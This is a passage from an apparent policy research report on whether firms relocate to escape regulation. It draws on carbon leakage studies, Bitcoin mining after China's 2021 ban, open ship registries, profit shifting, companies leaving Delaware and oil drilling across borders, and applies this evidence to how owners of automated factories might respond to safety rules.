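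The French firms had instead invested in cleaner production. Colmer and colleagues suggest that the carbon price made it worth buying energy-saving equipment, which is expensive at first but lowers running costs. The firms' response is an imperfect guide to how factories would react to safety rules, because a more efficient furnace recovers some of its cost through lower fuel bills, whereas an emergency shutdown system or a human supervisor may save the owner nothing in a normal year.

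Nicolas Koch and Houdou Basse Mama found a similar pattern among German firms, using the central bank's confidential records of investment abroad. The EU ETS had not increased investment outside the EU for the vast majority of regulated firms with international business, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*. The effect was especially small in energy-intensive sectors, where plants are expensive to replace. A small group of firms did invest more abroad. According to D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, these firms needed less capital, could move more easily, and were outside the sectors that the EU had classed as at risk. In a study of Italian firms, Borghesi, Franco and Marin found a weak increase in the number of new foreign subsidiaries and a larger increase in foreign subsidiaries' output.

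If free permits kept factories in Europe, firms that lost some of them should have suffered. Köveker and Sogalla (2025), in *Mitigation versus Competitiveness?*, tested this on German manufacturers, using a reform that cut some firms' free permits more than others'. Firms that lost more permits reduced their emissions per unit of output, apparently by using energy more efficiently rather than by buying dirty inputs from elsewhere. The loss had no statistically significant effect on their jobs, sales, investment or exports. This is evidence against the view that free permits fully explain the absence of leakage, though the firms lost only some of their permits. It also suggests that free permits weaken the incentive to cut emissions, contrary to the simple theory.

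In *Industry compensation under relocation risk*, Martin, Muûls and colleagues drew on interviews with managers of more than 700 manufacturing firms in six European countries. Managers of firms in the EU ETS were more likely than other managers to say that future carbon prices might make them shrink their European operations, but by no more than about 10%. Managers have reason to exaggerate when compensation depends on the risk that their firms will leave, so these modest answers are fairly persuasive.

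Martin and colleagues also argue that the EU was compensating the wrong firms. A payment is wasted if the firm would stay without it or leave despite it. Money does the most good where a small increase greatly reduces the chance of a firm leaving, especially if its departure would do a lot of damage. The EU instead gave free permits to whole industries that emitted or traded a lot. Martin and colleagues estimate that this overcompensated firms by about €6.7 billion a year, and that distributing the same total better would have cut the risk of job losses by two thirds. A government that wanted to pay robot factories to accept inspections would face the same problem, since it could not easily tell which owners would really leave without the payment.

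### Where investment and output moved

D'Arcangelo and Galeotti found more movement because they studied only new plants. They looked at where firms in the EU ETS built capacity between 2005 and 2012, and modelled each decision as a trade-off between cheaper carbon abroad and the higher cost of setting up and operating there. Higher carbon prices made firms less likely to build in a country, and the effect was stronger for dirtier firms. The effect disappeared when they treated all firms in an industry as equally dirty. Differences within an industry are lost in an average, and they matter because two steelmakers can use very different amounts of energy, and the one that uses more has more to gain by leaving.

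Little investment was diverted in total, and D'Arcangelo and Galeotti conclude that the diversion could not by itself justify the free permits. The environmental damage could be disproportionately large, however. They estimate that the same investment could produce up to 15 times as many emissions in a country with no carbon price and cheap coal and oil.

The EU ETS became stricter in its third phase, from 2013 to 2020. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* examines multinationals' foreign investment in those years and finds that the scheme drove polluting investment out of the countries it covers. Most studies of the earlier phases found little such effect, and this contrast supports the suspicion that the scheme was then too lax to give firms much reason to leave.

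The most striking evidence of movement to poor countries comes from Känzig, Marenz and Olbert's *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (2024). They began with over 1,500 multinationals that owned almost 16,000 subsidiaries in Africa. For each firm, they averaged the carbon prices of European countries, including both taxes and permits, and weighted each country by its share of the firm's European assets. They used assets from 2007 to 2009, before the study period, so that a firm's later moves could not affect the weights. By 2019, these national prices ranged from about €3 a tonne in Luxembourg to €55 in Sweden.

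When a firm's exposure rose by one standard deviation, or about €7 a tonne, emissions around its African sites rose by more than 2%. In the African countries furthest from meeting environmental targets, the increase was nearly 4%. In the others it was less than half as large and not statistically significant. The more exposed firms also reduced their plant and equipment in Europe by about 3%, though the evidence for this is weaker. Their worldwide total did not change significantly. Both results are what one would expect if the firms were shifting operations abroad.

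The African figures need some caution, because hardly anyone measures emissions at individual plants there. Känzig and colleagues used a map that divides each country's estimated emissions among squares about 11 kilometres wide, partly according to where people, roads and firms are, so a rise in one square could come from a growing town next to the plant. They could also locate and match only 4,519 of the subsidiaries, belonging to 776 firms. When they compared only subsidiaries in the same African country in the same year, the effect shrank to about 0.9% but remained significant.

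National carbon taxes seem to account for most of the effect. France introduced a tax in 2014, starting at only €7 a tonne, and Germany did not. Over the following years, emissions around the African subsidiaries of French firms rose by about 2.5% more than around those of German firms, and the gap exceeded 4% after four years. When Känzig and colleagues looked at EU ETS prices alone, they found no significant effect. They attribute this to the permit price being the same throughout Europe, which leaves too little variation between firms for their method to detect an effect. Another possibility is that free permits, which don't come with a tax, kept the EU ETS firms at home, but the first explanation is simpler.

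In California, some firms moved output between existing plants. The state opened its own permit market in 2013, covering power stations and factories that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) followed 2,806 American plants from 2010 to 2015 and compared firms that had trouble raising outside money with firms that did not. The firms that had trouble cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to plants elsewhere. At their plants in other states, emissions rose by 29% compared with plants whose owners had no Californian operations. Their total emissions increased by as much as 21%. The other firms did not detectably shift emissions.

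Access to credit could explain these differences. Suppose that the permit market cuts the return on a Californian plant from 10% to 8%, that a similar plant in Texas earns 9%, and that borrowing costs 5%. A firm that can borrow freely will run both plants, because both still earn more than the loan costs. A firm that can afford to run only one at full output will now choose Texas. Bartram and colleagues found that firms that shifted production preferred nearby or less regulated states. They mostly used spare capacity at similar plants they already had, which avoided most of the cost of moving.

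Electricity generation can shift even more easily, because a grid operator can buy from a different power station within minutes. Power stations outside the American permit markets have increased their output, especially gas-fired stations near the north-eastern states that price carbon. Economists who modelled the Californian scheme estimated that emissions elsewhere would rise by 45 tonnes for every 100 tonnes cut in the state, a leakage rate of 45%.

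### Why models predict more leakage than researchers measure

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed both the forecasts that economists made with models and the measurements that others made afterwards. The forecasts use the leakage rate:

leakage rate = rise in emissions elsewhere ÷ fall in emissions where the price applies

Across 25 modelling studies, estimates of the leakage rate ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means emissions also fall elsewhere, for example because a firm introduces cleaner equipment at all its plants. Something similar may have happened in Japan, where companies regulated in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama Prefecture also reduced emissions at their unregulated sites.

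The measured effects are mostly smaller. Chen and colleagues pooled the more reliable studies and found average effects of 3% on international trade and 4% on emissions that firms transfer to their own subsidiaries, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Only the effect on investment was clearly significant. It comes from four studies that measured different things, such as the number of subsidiaries or the value of acquisitions, so its direction is more informative than its size.

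Part of the gap arises because the models count leakage that involves no relocation. If Europe burns less coal, the world price of coal falls, and power stations in other countries burn more of it. A model of the whole world economy can include this effect, but a study that compares regulated firms with unregulated ones can't detect it. Safety rules for robot factories would have no obvious equivalent effect, so the 27% average would be a poor forecast of how much autonomous industry might relocate.

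The models may also understate relocation. Many assume that capital cannot move between countries, which rules out the kind of leakage with the strongest measured evidence. Free permits are another reason for the gap, because they protected the most exposed industries during most of the years the trade studies cover.

In the modelling studies, a higher carbon price does not go with a higher leakage rate, which is the leaked emissions as a share of the emissions cut. But the total leaked can still rise. If a price of €20 cuts 100 million tonnes and leaks 20 million, and a price of €60 cuts 300 million and leaks 60 million, the rate is 20% in both cases but three times as much has leaked. In practice, firms have responded even to very low prices, as in China's regional pilot schemes, where permits averaged about $5 a tonne and firms were investing more in places without a carbon price within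 about three years.

In the modelling studies, the leakage rate falls by about 5 percentage points for every additional 10 percentage points of global emissions covered. It also matters which countries join. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort, because China has a large market and makes many energy-intensive goods. Countermeasures such as a charge on the carbon in imports lower the rate by about 9 percentage points but do not eliminate leakage.

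The effect of wider coverage is more encouraging than Binder's argument that one willing country is enough to defeat everyone else's refusal. The difference depends largely on how fast that country could grow. A small country outside a carbon agreement can't quickly take over the world's steelmaking, because it would run short of plants and workers. But if robots let it double its industrial capacity every year, it would have about a thousand times as much after ten years. An agreement covering most of the world would then delay relocation more than prevent it.

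### Old plants, new plants and the choice of destination

Separating existing plants from new ones resolves much of the disagreement between the studies. Colmer and colleagues followed firms that already had factories in France, and these firms adapted. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti studied decisions about where to build next, and some of these changed. The cost of moving, M, explains the difference. It also explains why output shifted away from existing plants in California, since their owners had idle capacity in other states and could move production at little cost.

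Most studies of the EU ETS cover eight years or fewer, but a cement works can last for decades. Owners who intend to leave may run an old plant until it wears out and then build its replacement abroad, so the move would not show up for many years. The steady growth of the French effect in Africa is consistent with such a delay. The Chinese pilots show that firms can also respond quickly, at least when they are already about to invest.

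The findings on where emissions move are harder to reconcile. Känzig and colleagues found most leakage to the African countries with the laxest rules. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that regulated firms with operations in lax regions were no more likely than others to shift emissions out of Europe. However, the regions in that study were as large as continents, and North America was among the laxest. A firm that moves production from Germany to the United States escapes the carbon price but may not find cheaper land or labour. Känzig and colleagues could distinguish between individual African countries, and the firms they studied already had subsidiaries there. Expanding an existing business in a poorly regulated country is much less risky than entering one for the first time.

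Firms also seem to care whether a difference in rules will last. Känzig and colleagues found little sign that multinationals moved operations to European countries with lower carbon prices, even though these were nearby and had reliable courts. They suggest that the firms expected carbon prices within Europe to converge. That would fit what Ederington and colleagues suggest, that firms with expensive plants ignore advantages they expect to be temporary.

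Autonomous industry would more closely resemble the cases where production moved. Most of its plants would be new, and even very rich owners might behave like the California firms that were short of money. If robots and chips were scarce because everyone wanted to build at once, an owner could not open every profitable factory. Each factory in a strict country would use machines that could have gone to a lax one, so even a modest difference in returns could decide where the owner built first.

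## Which activities have moved fastest to escape rules?

Bitcoin mining has moved faster than any factory in the research on pollution rules and carbon prices. After China banned it in June 2021, the world's mining power fell by 38% in a month. By the end of the year it was almost back at its old level, and the United States had the largest share. Shipowners and multinational companies have escaped rules on a larger scale, but mostly on paper. They register ships under foreign flags and report profits in low-tax countries, while the factories that earned those profits stay where they are. A safety inspector needs access to the machine, so it matters whether the owners moved machines, legal registrations or only reported profits.

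### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Miners run specialised computers that make trillions of guesses a second at a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer first adds the next batch of payments to a shared record and earns new coins. Researchers measure mining power in exahashes per second (EH/s), or quintillions of guesses per second. A mine is probably the nearest thing yet to autonomous industry. It consists of racks of near-identical machines, a power supply, an internet connection and a few technicians. One person can carry a machine, and a coin is worth the same wherever the miner earned it.

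China hosted 75.5% of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2019, the earliest month in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's records. Its share was already falling well before the ban, according to the Centre's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, notes that the 38% fall in world mining power in June 2021 roughly matched China's remaining share, which suggests that Chinese miners all switched off at about the same time. Mining power recovered by 20% over the next two months. The Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that it rose from a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June to 194 EH/s on 21 December.

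The table shows each country's percentage share of world mining power. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the Cambridge researchers. Those for late 2025 are industry estimates from Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) and Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*.

| Country | End of April 2021 | End of August 2021 | January 2022 | Late 2025 |
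|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 46 | 0 (reported) | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| United States | 16.8 | 35.4 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 | – |
| Russia | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 15.5 |

Other countries' shares of Bitcoin mining rose up to August 2021 partly because China's fell from 46% to zero. That drop alone would have multiplied every other country's share by 1/0.54, or about 1.85, even if no machine had crossed a border. Russia's share would have risen from 6.8% to 12.6%, more than it actually reached, so these figures are no evidence that miners preferred Russia. The United States would have reached only 31% and Kazakhstan 15%, and both exceeded that. American mining power grew from 26 EH/s in June to 43 EH/s in August and 71 EH/s in January 2022. But it had already grown by two thirds in the first half of 2021, and some of the later growth must have come from new machines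 that would have gone there anyway.

The August figure of zero for China is almost certainly wrong. In September, recorded Chinese mining jumped to 30 EH/s, or 22% of the world total. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have found or built hidden sites on that scale in a month. They think it more likely that many miners had carried on in secret and used proxy servers to appear to be abroad. Germany and Ireland had recorded shares of several percent in August, though the researchers know of no meaningful mining in either country. The fall in total mining power was real, since it doesn't depend on where miners appear to be, but less mining left China than the August figures implied.

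Kazakhstan's boom was short, with mining peaking at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power cuts late in the year and a week-long internet shutdown in January forced miners to suspend work, and the government responded to the electricity shortages by raising taxes on mining and pursuing unregistered miners. By January, mining power was 9% below its peak. The country's share fell much further, because mining was growing quickly elsewhere. Ederington and colleagues suggested that firms with low plant costs can pursue even a short-lived advantage, and miners fit that description well. They could set up in Kazakhstan without much confidence in its grid or government, because they could leave again.

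China's ban is still in force, but about a seventh of the world's mining takes place there. Miner Weekly puts it at about 145 EH/s in late 2025, more than three times the January 2022 level, although newer machines are much faster, so the number of machines may not have grown. Miners have returned for cheap electricity and spare data-centre capacity in energy-rich provinces, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Equipment sales also suggest a rebound. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Coinspeaker. Because their operations are portable, miners can hide within a country as well as leave it. The Cambridge researchers describe underground miners scattering small operations and using off-grid electricity.

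### What decided where miners went

Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of cheap power from the effect of lax rules. Miners leaving China needed a country that allowed mining, and many countries did. Among those countries, electricity and available sites seem to have mattered more than light regulation. Georgia, Texas and Kentucky had over half of American mining at the end of 2021, and the Cambridge researchers suggest cheap power, available hosting capacity and favourable legislation as possible reasons. But New York had almost 10% and California almost 8%, and neither state is known for light regulation. Canada is stable and has plenty of hydroelectric power, yet its mining grew only from 11.5 to 12.2 EH/s between August and January. Perhaps it had fewer sites ready to take machines at short notice.

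In Russia, political risk seems to have outweighed cheap energy for a while. The country has vast energy reserves and borders China, but mining there fell from 13.6 to 8.7 EH/s over the same months of 2021. The Cambridge researchers suspect that the central bank frightened miners away by campaigning to outlaw the business. By late 2025, however, Russia was the second-largest host of mining, despite the war in Ukraine and the sanctions that followed.

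Most miners thus moved to the United States, a permissive but stable jurisdiction, while a smaller group moved to a country with weaker institutions and soon ran into trouble. The Cambridge researchers cite work in the journal *Joule* suggesting that China's ban increased Bitcoin's environmental footprint.

### Ships that change flag

Every merchant ship must be registered in a country, and it flies that country's flag and follows its law on safety and working conditions on board. Traditional registries mostly take ships with an owner or crew from the country concerned. An open registry accepts foreign-owned ships with minimal nationality requirements, as World Ports' *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* explains. Critics call such registries flags of convenience. A Greek owner who switches a tanker to the Liberian flag changes the law that applies on board, but can keep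 the same route, cargo and home office in Athens.

Most of the world fleet has taken this option. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) puts the fleet's carrying capacity at 2.5 billion tons on 1 January 2026. Liberia registers 447 million tons of that, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, so these three small economies account for about 45% of the total. The ten largest open registries together have 55% of merchant tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

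Ship ownership and shipbuilding have not moved to the countries where ships are registered. Greek, Chinese and Japanese companies own the largest fleets. Greek owners have 397 million tons of shipping, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag. Shipyards in China, South Korea and Japan completed 91% of new tonnage in 2025, and none of the three countries with the leading registries is a major shipbuilder.

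The biggest open registries do not have poor safety records by the available measures, which suggests that owners don't choose flags mainly to avoid safety rules. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria, the same standard that China, Greece and Japan met. The table comes from the International Chamber of Shipping, whose members are shipowners' associations with an interest in defending open registries. Its criteria include inspection results and ratification of the main treaties, which do not measure accident rates. Still, the large registries evidently value a good record, partly because ports can inspect and detain visiting ships under any flag.

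Panama's ship registry gave up business to improve its record. European and Canadian port authorities, which grade flags by inspection results, had moved Panama from their White List to their Grey List. According to Lloyd's List, the registry removed ships of the shadow fleet, which carries oil in defiance of sanctions, and set new age limits. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* reports that it also screened new applicants more strictly and targeted high-risk ships before they reached European ports. Panama regained its White List place and lost about 5% of its tonnage.

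Some of the worst ships now sail under no genuine flag. PortCalls' *IMO Legal Committee approves new ship registration guidelines* reports that the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, recorded 529 ships under false flags in the year to April 2026. These ships claim to belong to a registry that never accepted them or that is fraudulent. The agency has approved guidelines for registries but acknowledges that no binding international framework regulates registration, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*. Tighter standards at the large registries have therefore improved much of the fleet but left a dangerous minority of ships outside them.

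### Profits that move without the factories

Multinationals can move profit more easily than shipowners can change flags. *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* (Gidron, Wier and Zucman) describes three methods. A subsidiary in a high-tax country can sell goods cheaply to a sister company in a tax haven and buy them back at a high price. It can borrow from the sister company and pay it interest. Or the group can transfer a patent or trademark to the haven, so that the high-tax subsidiary must pay royalties to use it.

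Suppose a factory makes a profit of €100 million a year in a country that taxes profit at 30%. Its owner transfers the factory's patents to a subsidiary in a country with a 10% rate, and the subsidiary charges the factory €80 million a year in royalties. The factory operates as before, but the group now pays €6 million in tax on the €20 million left at the factory and €8 million on the royalties, for a total of €14 million instead of €30 million.

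Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, estimated the scale of profit shifting by comparing profits with wages. Foreign-owned firms are slightly less profitable than local ones in most countries but far more profitable in tax havens. In Ireland, foreign firms report about $8 of profit for every dollar they pay in wages, compared with about 50 cents at local firms. Tørsløv and colleagues assume the two ratios would be equal without profit shifting, so they count about $7.50 of every $8 as shifted. Across all havens, they estimated that multinationals shifted $616 billion in 2015, or 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries.

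Gidron and colleagues extended the series and found that the amount of profit shifted reached $1,038 billion in 2023, but foreign profits had grown faster, so the share shifted fell to 34%. All the decline since 2018 came from American multinationals, whose share fell from over 50% to 41% after the United States cut its corporate tax rate and penalised some kinds of shifting. The share for other countries' firms rose from 27% to 31%. In 1975 the worldwide share was only about 4%, though the estimates before 2015 rest on additional assumptions.

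This method would fail for autonomous industry. A robot factory would earn large profits and pay almost no wages, so its ratio of profits to wages would look like a shell company's. That is not a serious problem yet, because Tørsløv and colleagues found that heavier use of capital explained at most 10% of the extra profitability in havens. But if real factories without workers began to appear in low-tax countries, governments would need to count machines or measure electricity use to distinguish them from shell companies.

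### How much real investment responds to tax

Taxes also affect where firms put buildings and machines, but less than they affect reported profits. In an early draft, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2018) went further and argued that low-tax countries attract paper profits and not machines. Their example was Google's parent company, which had $19.2 billion of revenue in Bermuda in 2016 with hardly any staff or equipment there.

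Economists usually express the response to taxes as a semi-elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity when the tax rate rises by one percentage point. In *The Tax-Elasticity of Tangible Fixed Assets*, Mc Auliffe, Thunecke and Wamser (2023) use more than 24 million observations of firms to estimate it at −0.41 for buildings, machines and other physical assets. Heckemeyer and Overesch reviewed 25 studies and put it at about −0.8 for reported profits. A tax rate ten percentage points higher would therefore go with about 4% less physical capital and 8% less reported profit. The comparison is rough because the studies measure tax rates differently.

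The tax on an extra machine is also much lower than the headline rate, because firms can deduct the machine's cost over time. Mc Auliffe and colleagues calculate it as

EMTR = (τ − τδ) / (1 − τδ)

EMTR is the effective marginal tax rate, the tax rate on an investment that only just pays for itself. τ is the headline rate, and δ is the present value of the tax deductions for a machine, as a share of its price. In 2010, France had a headline rate of 34.4% and a δ of 0.81 for machinery, so its effective rate was 9.1%. Cutting the headline rate by ten points would have lowered the effective rate to 5.8%. By the −0.41 estimate, firms would then have owned only about 1.3% more machinery.

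Other evidence points to a larger response. In *FDI and Taxation*, Feld and Heckemeyer (2011) collected 704 estimates for foreign direct investment and found a median semi-elasticity of 2.49 in absolute value, about six times the figure for physical assets. They detected publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, which probably explains some of the gap. FDI also includes purchases of existing firms. But part of the gap may be real. Mc Auliffe and colleagues mainly measure how much firms invest where they already are, whereas a firm choosing a country for a new plant looks at the average tax rate on the whole project, which in the French example was 27.4%, three times the marginal rate. The larger response is therefore more relevant to an industry made up mostly of new plants.

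Firms are less inclined to move their machines when they can shift their profits instead. Mc Auliffe and colleagues grouped firms by the lowest tax rate in the same corporate group, and found a statistically significant response of machinery to tax only where that rate was above about 24%. A company with a subsidiary in a haven can keep its factory in a high-tax country and avoid much of the tax. If safety rules apply to the plant itself, however, an owner who wants to avoid them has to put the robots somewhere else. The modest response of machinery to tax may therefore understate its response to safety rules of similar cost.

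Physical capital already seems somewhat more mobile than labour. The OECD calls a place an investment hub if it takes in foreign investment far out of proportion to its size. *OECD CbCR Data Reveal Persistent BEPS Practices in 2022* (Asmadeus, 2025) reports that multinationals had 18% of their profits, 12% of their tangible assets and only 4% of their employees in these hubs in 2022. The gap between assets and employees could arise because low taxes attract plants that need few workers, or because the hubs happen to specialise in activities such as ports and refineries. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026) finds that the mismatch between profits and real activity persisted in 2023.

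### Companies leaving Delaware

Changing a company's legal home is cheap, but few companies have done it. Departures from Delaware sped up after January 2024, when a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion Tesla pay package in *Tornetta v. Musk*. The ruling treated Musk as controlling the pay decision though he owned only 21.9% of the shares. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is “DExit” real?* (2026) describes a growing concern that Delaware's courts were losing their reputation for predictability. Leaving had also become easier in 2022, when Delaware began requiring approval from only a simple majority of shareholders instead of all of them, according to Inference Magazine.

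Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that moved their incorporation out of Delaware between January 2024 and July 2026, mostly to Texas or Nevada. Five moved in. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, including Dell, which was worth $258 billion. Nearly 3,600 American companies worth at least $250 million trade on the two main stock exchanges, and Taft's *Is the Reincorporation of Public Companies Away From Delaware (DEXIT) a Thing?* puts more than half of all US public companies in Delaware. Fewer than 2% of Delaware's large companies have therefore left. Lawyers interviewed for Anderson's *The race for corporate America* (2026) saw no mass exodus.

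Most firms going public still choose Delaware, whose share rose from 77% in 2025 to 87% in the first half of 2026. By value, however, its share was only 7%, because SpaceX went public as a Texas company at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. If a handful of very large owners built most of autonomous industry, their choices of jurisdiction might similarly outweigh, by value, those of most other companies.

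The companies that leave are often those with the most to gain. Taft explains that states such as Texas and Nevada define directors' duties more clearly by statute and make directors less likely to be personally liable. This is worth most to a founder who dominates the company and fears lawsuits from other shareholders. Michael Dell held 78% of the votes at Dell. At Archer Aviation, which makes electric aircraft, a proposal to move to Texas won only 31% in June 2026 and failed. In the inequality C(A) − C(B) > D + M, the cost of moving is close to zero for all these firms, but the gain is also close to zero for most of them.

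### Would a steelworks or a robot factory move as fast?

Bitcoin miners could move quickly because their machines were standard and portable, they needed few workers, they could deliver their output from anywhere, and China had banned mining instead of just making it more expensive. Shipowners and multinationals responded to much smaller savings, but they only had to move a registration or a profit. Of the activities compared here, only mining moved large numbers of machines within months, and it took a ban to make that happen.

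A ban gives a company a reason to move quickly, not just to move. Suppose a miner owns 10,000 machines that each earn $8 a day after paying for electricity. Every month they sit idle costs $2.4 million. If freight costs $50 a machine, the move costs $500,000, which the miner earns back within a week of restarting. A safety rule that took away a tenth of the earnings would cost $240,000 a month. Moving would still pay for itself eventually, but the miner could wait for a good site with cheap power.

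No fully autonomous steelworks or robot factory has yet faced a ban, so the table below rests on reasoning and not on observed cases.

| Condition | Bitcoin mine | Automated steelworks | Robot factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, portable machines | Yes | No | Partly |
| Few workers | Yes | Yes, once built | Yes, once built |
| Output deliverable from anywhere | Yes, over the internet | Partly, by sea | Mostly |
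| Ban instead of a cost | Yes, in 2021 | Depends on the government | Depends on the government |

Automation would remove the steelworks' need for a large workforce nearby, but it would do little to make the plant portable. Builders construct a blast furnace on site, and its owner can't load it onto a ship. The owner couldn't hide the plant either, because people can see a steelworks from miles away. If a government banned automated steelmaking, production there would stop at once, and foreign producers could replace it only by using spare capacity or building new works over several years. The ban would therefore work much better at home than China's ban on mining did, even if most of the next generation of plants went abroad. Producers do ship the steel itself around the world, although it is heavy for its price, and Karlsson found that strict environmental rules cut steel exports.

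A robot factory is closer to a Bitcoin mine. Its owner could unbolt the robots and many of the machine tools, ship them in containers and set them up again. The finished robots would be valuable for their weight, so distance from customers would matter little. But the factory would still need motors, chips and other parts, and a new site far from suppliers would be slow to start. An owner probably wouldn't accept that delay just to avoid inspections, but might accept it to escape a ban or a permit process that took several years.

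The owner may not need to move the factory. If robots can build more robots, a small shipment is enough to start a new industrial base. If capacity doubled every year, as in Binder's calculation, a firm that sent a tenth of its robots abroad would have its original capacity there after about three years and four months, provided the host could keep supplying power and materials. Kazakhstan's mining power was shrinking within half a year of China's ban, and a factory that doubled every year would demand much more from a grid.

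## Do weak institutions keep capital away?

Weak institutions keep a lot of capital away, though rich deposits of oil or ore can still attract it. Much of the evidence comes from the oil industry, which already resembles autonomous industry because it needs very expensive equipment and few local workers. A Bitcoin miner who distrusted the government of Kazakhstan could move the machines abroad, but the owner of an oil field or a steelworks can't do the same. A government that knows this has less reason to keep its promises to the owner.

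### Why a finished plant is exposed

An investor has the most bargaining power before building anything. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion and then earns $200 million a year after running costs. If the owner dismantled it, the equipment would sell for $200 million, and that money would earn $20 million a year elsewhere at 10%. The government could take almost $180 million a year in new taxes, fees or bribes, and the owner would still do better by staying. The economist Raymond Vernon called this loss of bargaining power the obsolescing bargain.

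The cost of moving, M, therefore also traps plants in countries whose governments break their promises. An owner who expects this will either build elsewhere or demand a higher return.

Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, show how to calculate that return. They define expropriation broadly, to include surprise taxes, theft by private parties and the actions of capricious or ineffective courts. For simplicity, they assume that an investor has a probability π of losing everything each year. If safe investments elsewhere return r, the risky one must return R, where

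(1 + R)(1 − π) = 1 + r

The risk premium, R − r, equals π(1 + r)/(1 − π). If safe investments return 8% and the yearly chance of expropriation is 3%, the premium is about 3.3 percentage points, or roughly $330 million a year on a $10 billion data-centre campus. If the yearly chance is 0.5%, the premium is only about $54 million, which a firm might well accept to avoid an expensive rule. These premiums only bring the investor's average return up to the safe return. Over 20 years, a 3% yearly chance of expropriation amounts to a 46% chance of losing the plant, and most investors would want a higher premium for bearing that risk.

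*Does the Shadow of Risk Fall on Asset Prices* examines 1,655 deals for oil and gas reserves between 2000 and 2006 and finds that political risk lowered the price buyers paid, after accounting for other influences on price.

Bohn and Deacon found that oil companies explored less and extracted more slowly in countries where ownership was less secure, even though one might expect fear of expropriation to make them pump as fast as they could. Companies have to pay for wells and equipment before any oil comes out, and few will do so if they expect to lose them. Forests shrank faster in such countries, probably because clearing trees takes mostly labour and leaves little equipment to seize. Automation would make more industries depend on expensive equipment, as oil does. A logging company that replaced its crews with robots would have more equipment to lose, and might become choosier about where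 it worked.

### Oil wells on either side of a border

Comparing oil investment across countries is difficult because some countries have more oil. *Institutions and the Location of Oil Exploration* (Cust and Harding, 2017) therefore compares land on either side of national borders. An oil basin often extends under both countries, so a company choosing between two sites a few kilometres apart faces much the same geology under different governments.

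Cust and Harding used a database of more than 100,000 exploration wells and studied only borders that had not changed since 1965. For each pair of neighbours, they identified the better-governed country mainly by its political rights up to 1965, then counted the wells that companies drilled between 1966 and 2010. Because they measured institutions before the drilling, later oil money could not have influenced the ranking. They divided the land near each border into strips 100 metres wide and looked for a sudden change in drilling at the border.

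Within 10 kilometres of the borders, companies drilled 4,724 wells on the better-governed side and 2,112 on the other. These totals exaggerate the difference somewhat because the sample has more strips on the better-governed side, which had about two thirds more wells per strip. The main estimate in the 2017 version is lower, at 36% more wells (5.6 instead of 4.1), but it leaves out every strip where nobody drilled. The published version, Cust and Harding (2020), covers 88 countries and estimates more than twice as much drilling on the better-governed side.

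The border between Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo runs along one such basin. Companies drilled over 60 wells on the Ugandan side in the decade or so after 2002 and none on the Congolese side. Uganda was not especially well governed, but its political-rights score was better than Congo's.

Cust and Harding found no sign that countries with better institutions had acquired the land with more oil, which would have made the comparison misleading. Oil-bearing basins were equally common on both sides of the border, and exploration wells were equally likely to find something. Cust and Harding also extended the area to 250 kilometres from the border and left out the nearest five, because companies may race to drain deposits that cross a border, which would make drilling there unusual. The better-governed side still had 49% more wells per drilled strip.

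It is less clear that fear of expropriation explains the gap. Governments decide whether to offer drilling rights, and Mexico banned foreign companies from drilling from 1938 to 2013. The study can't distinguish cases where companies stayed away from cases where governments kept them out. Its main measure also reflects democracy rather than the security of property. The Gulf monarchies that now host large data centres would rank low for political rights, although foreign investors there seldom fear seizure. A measure of constraints on the head of government, which economists often use for the security of property, accounted for 12% to 16% more wells after the researchers allowed for the broader measures.

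The six largest private oil companies were more sensitive to institutions than state-owned companies were. If listed American firms built most of autonomous industry, they might avoid badly governed countries that a state-owned Chinese firm would accept.

### Does corruption hide the appeal of lax rules?

Countries with lax environmental rules are often corrupt. If lax rules attract investors and corruption repels them, researchers who look only at the rules may find no effect. Javorcik and Wei (2004), in *Pollution Havens and Foreign Direct Investment*, tested this in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where environmental standards varied widely and foreign investment had been negligible until 1989.

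One study used a 1995 survey of multinationals to record whether each of 143 firms had invested, or had concrete plans to invest, in each of 25 countries. It tested whether countries with strict environmental rules attracted fewer firms of any kind, and whether polluting firms in particular preferred lax countries. One measure of strictness was how many of three international environmental treaties a country had joined.

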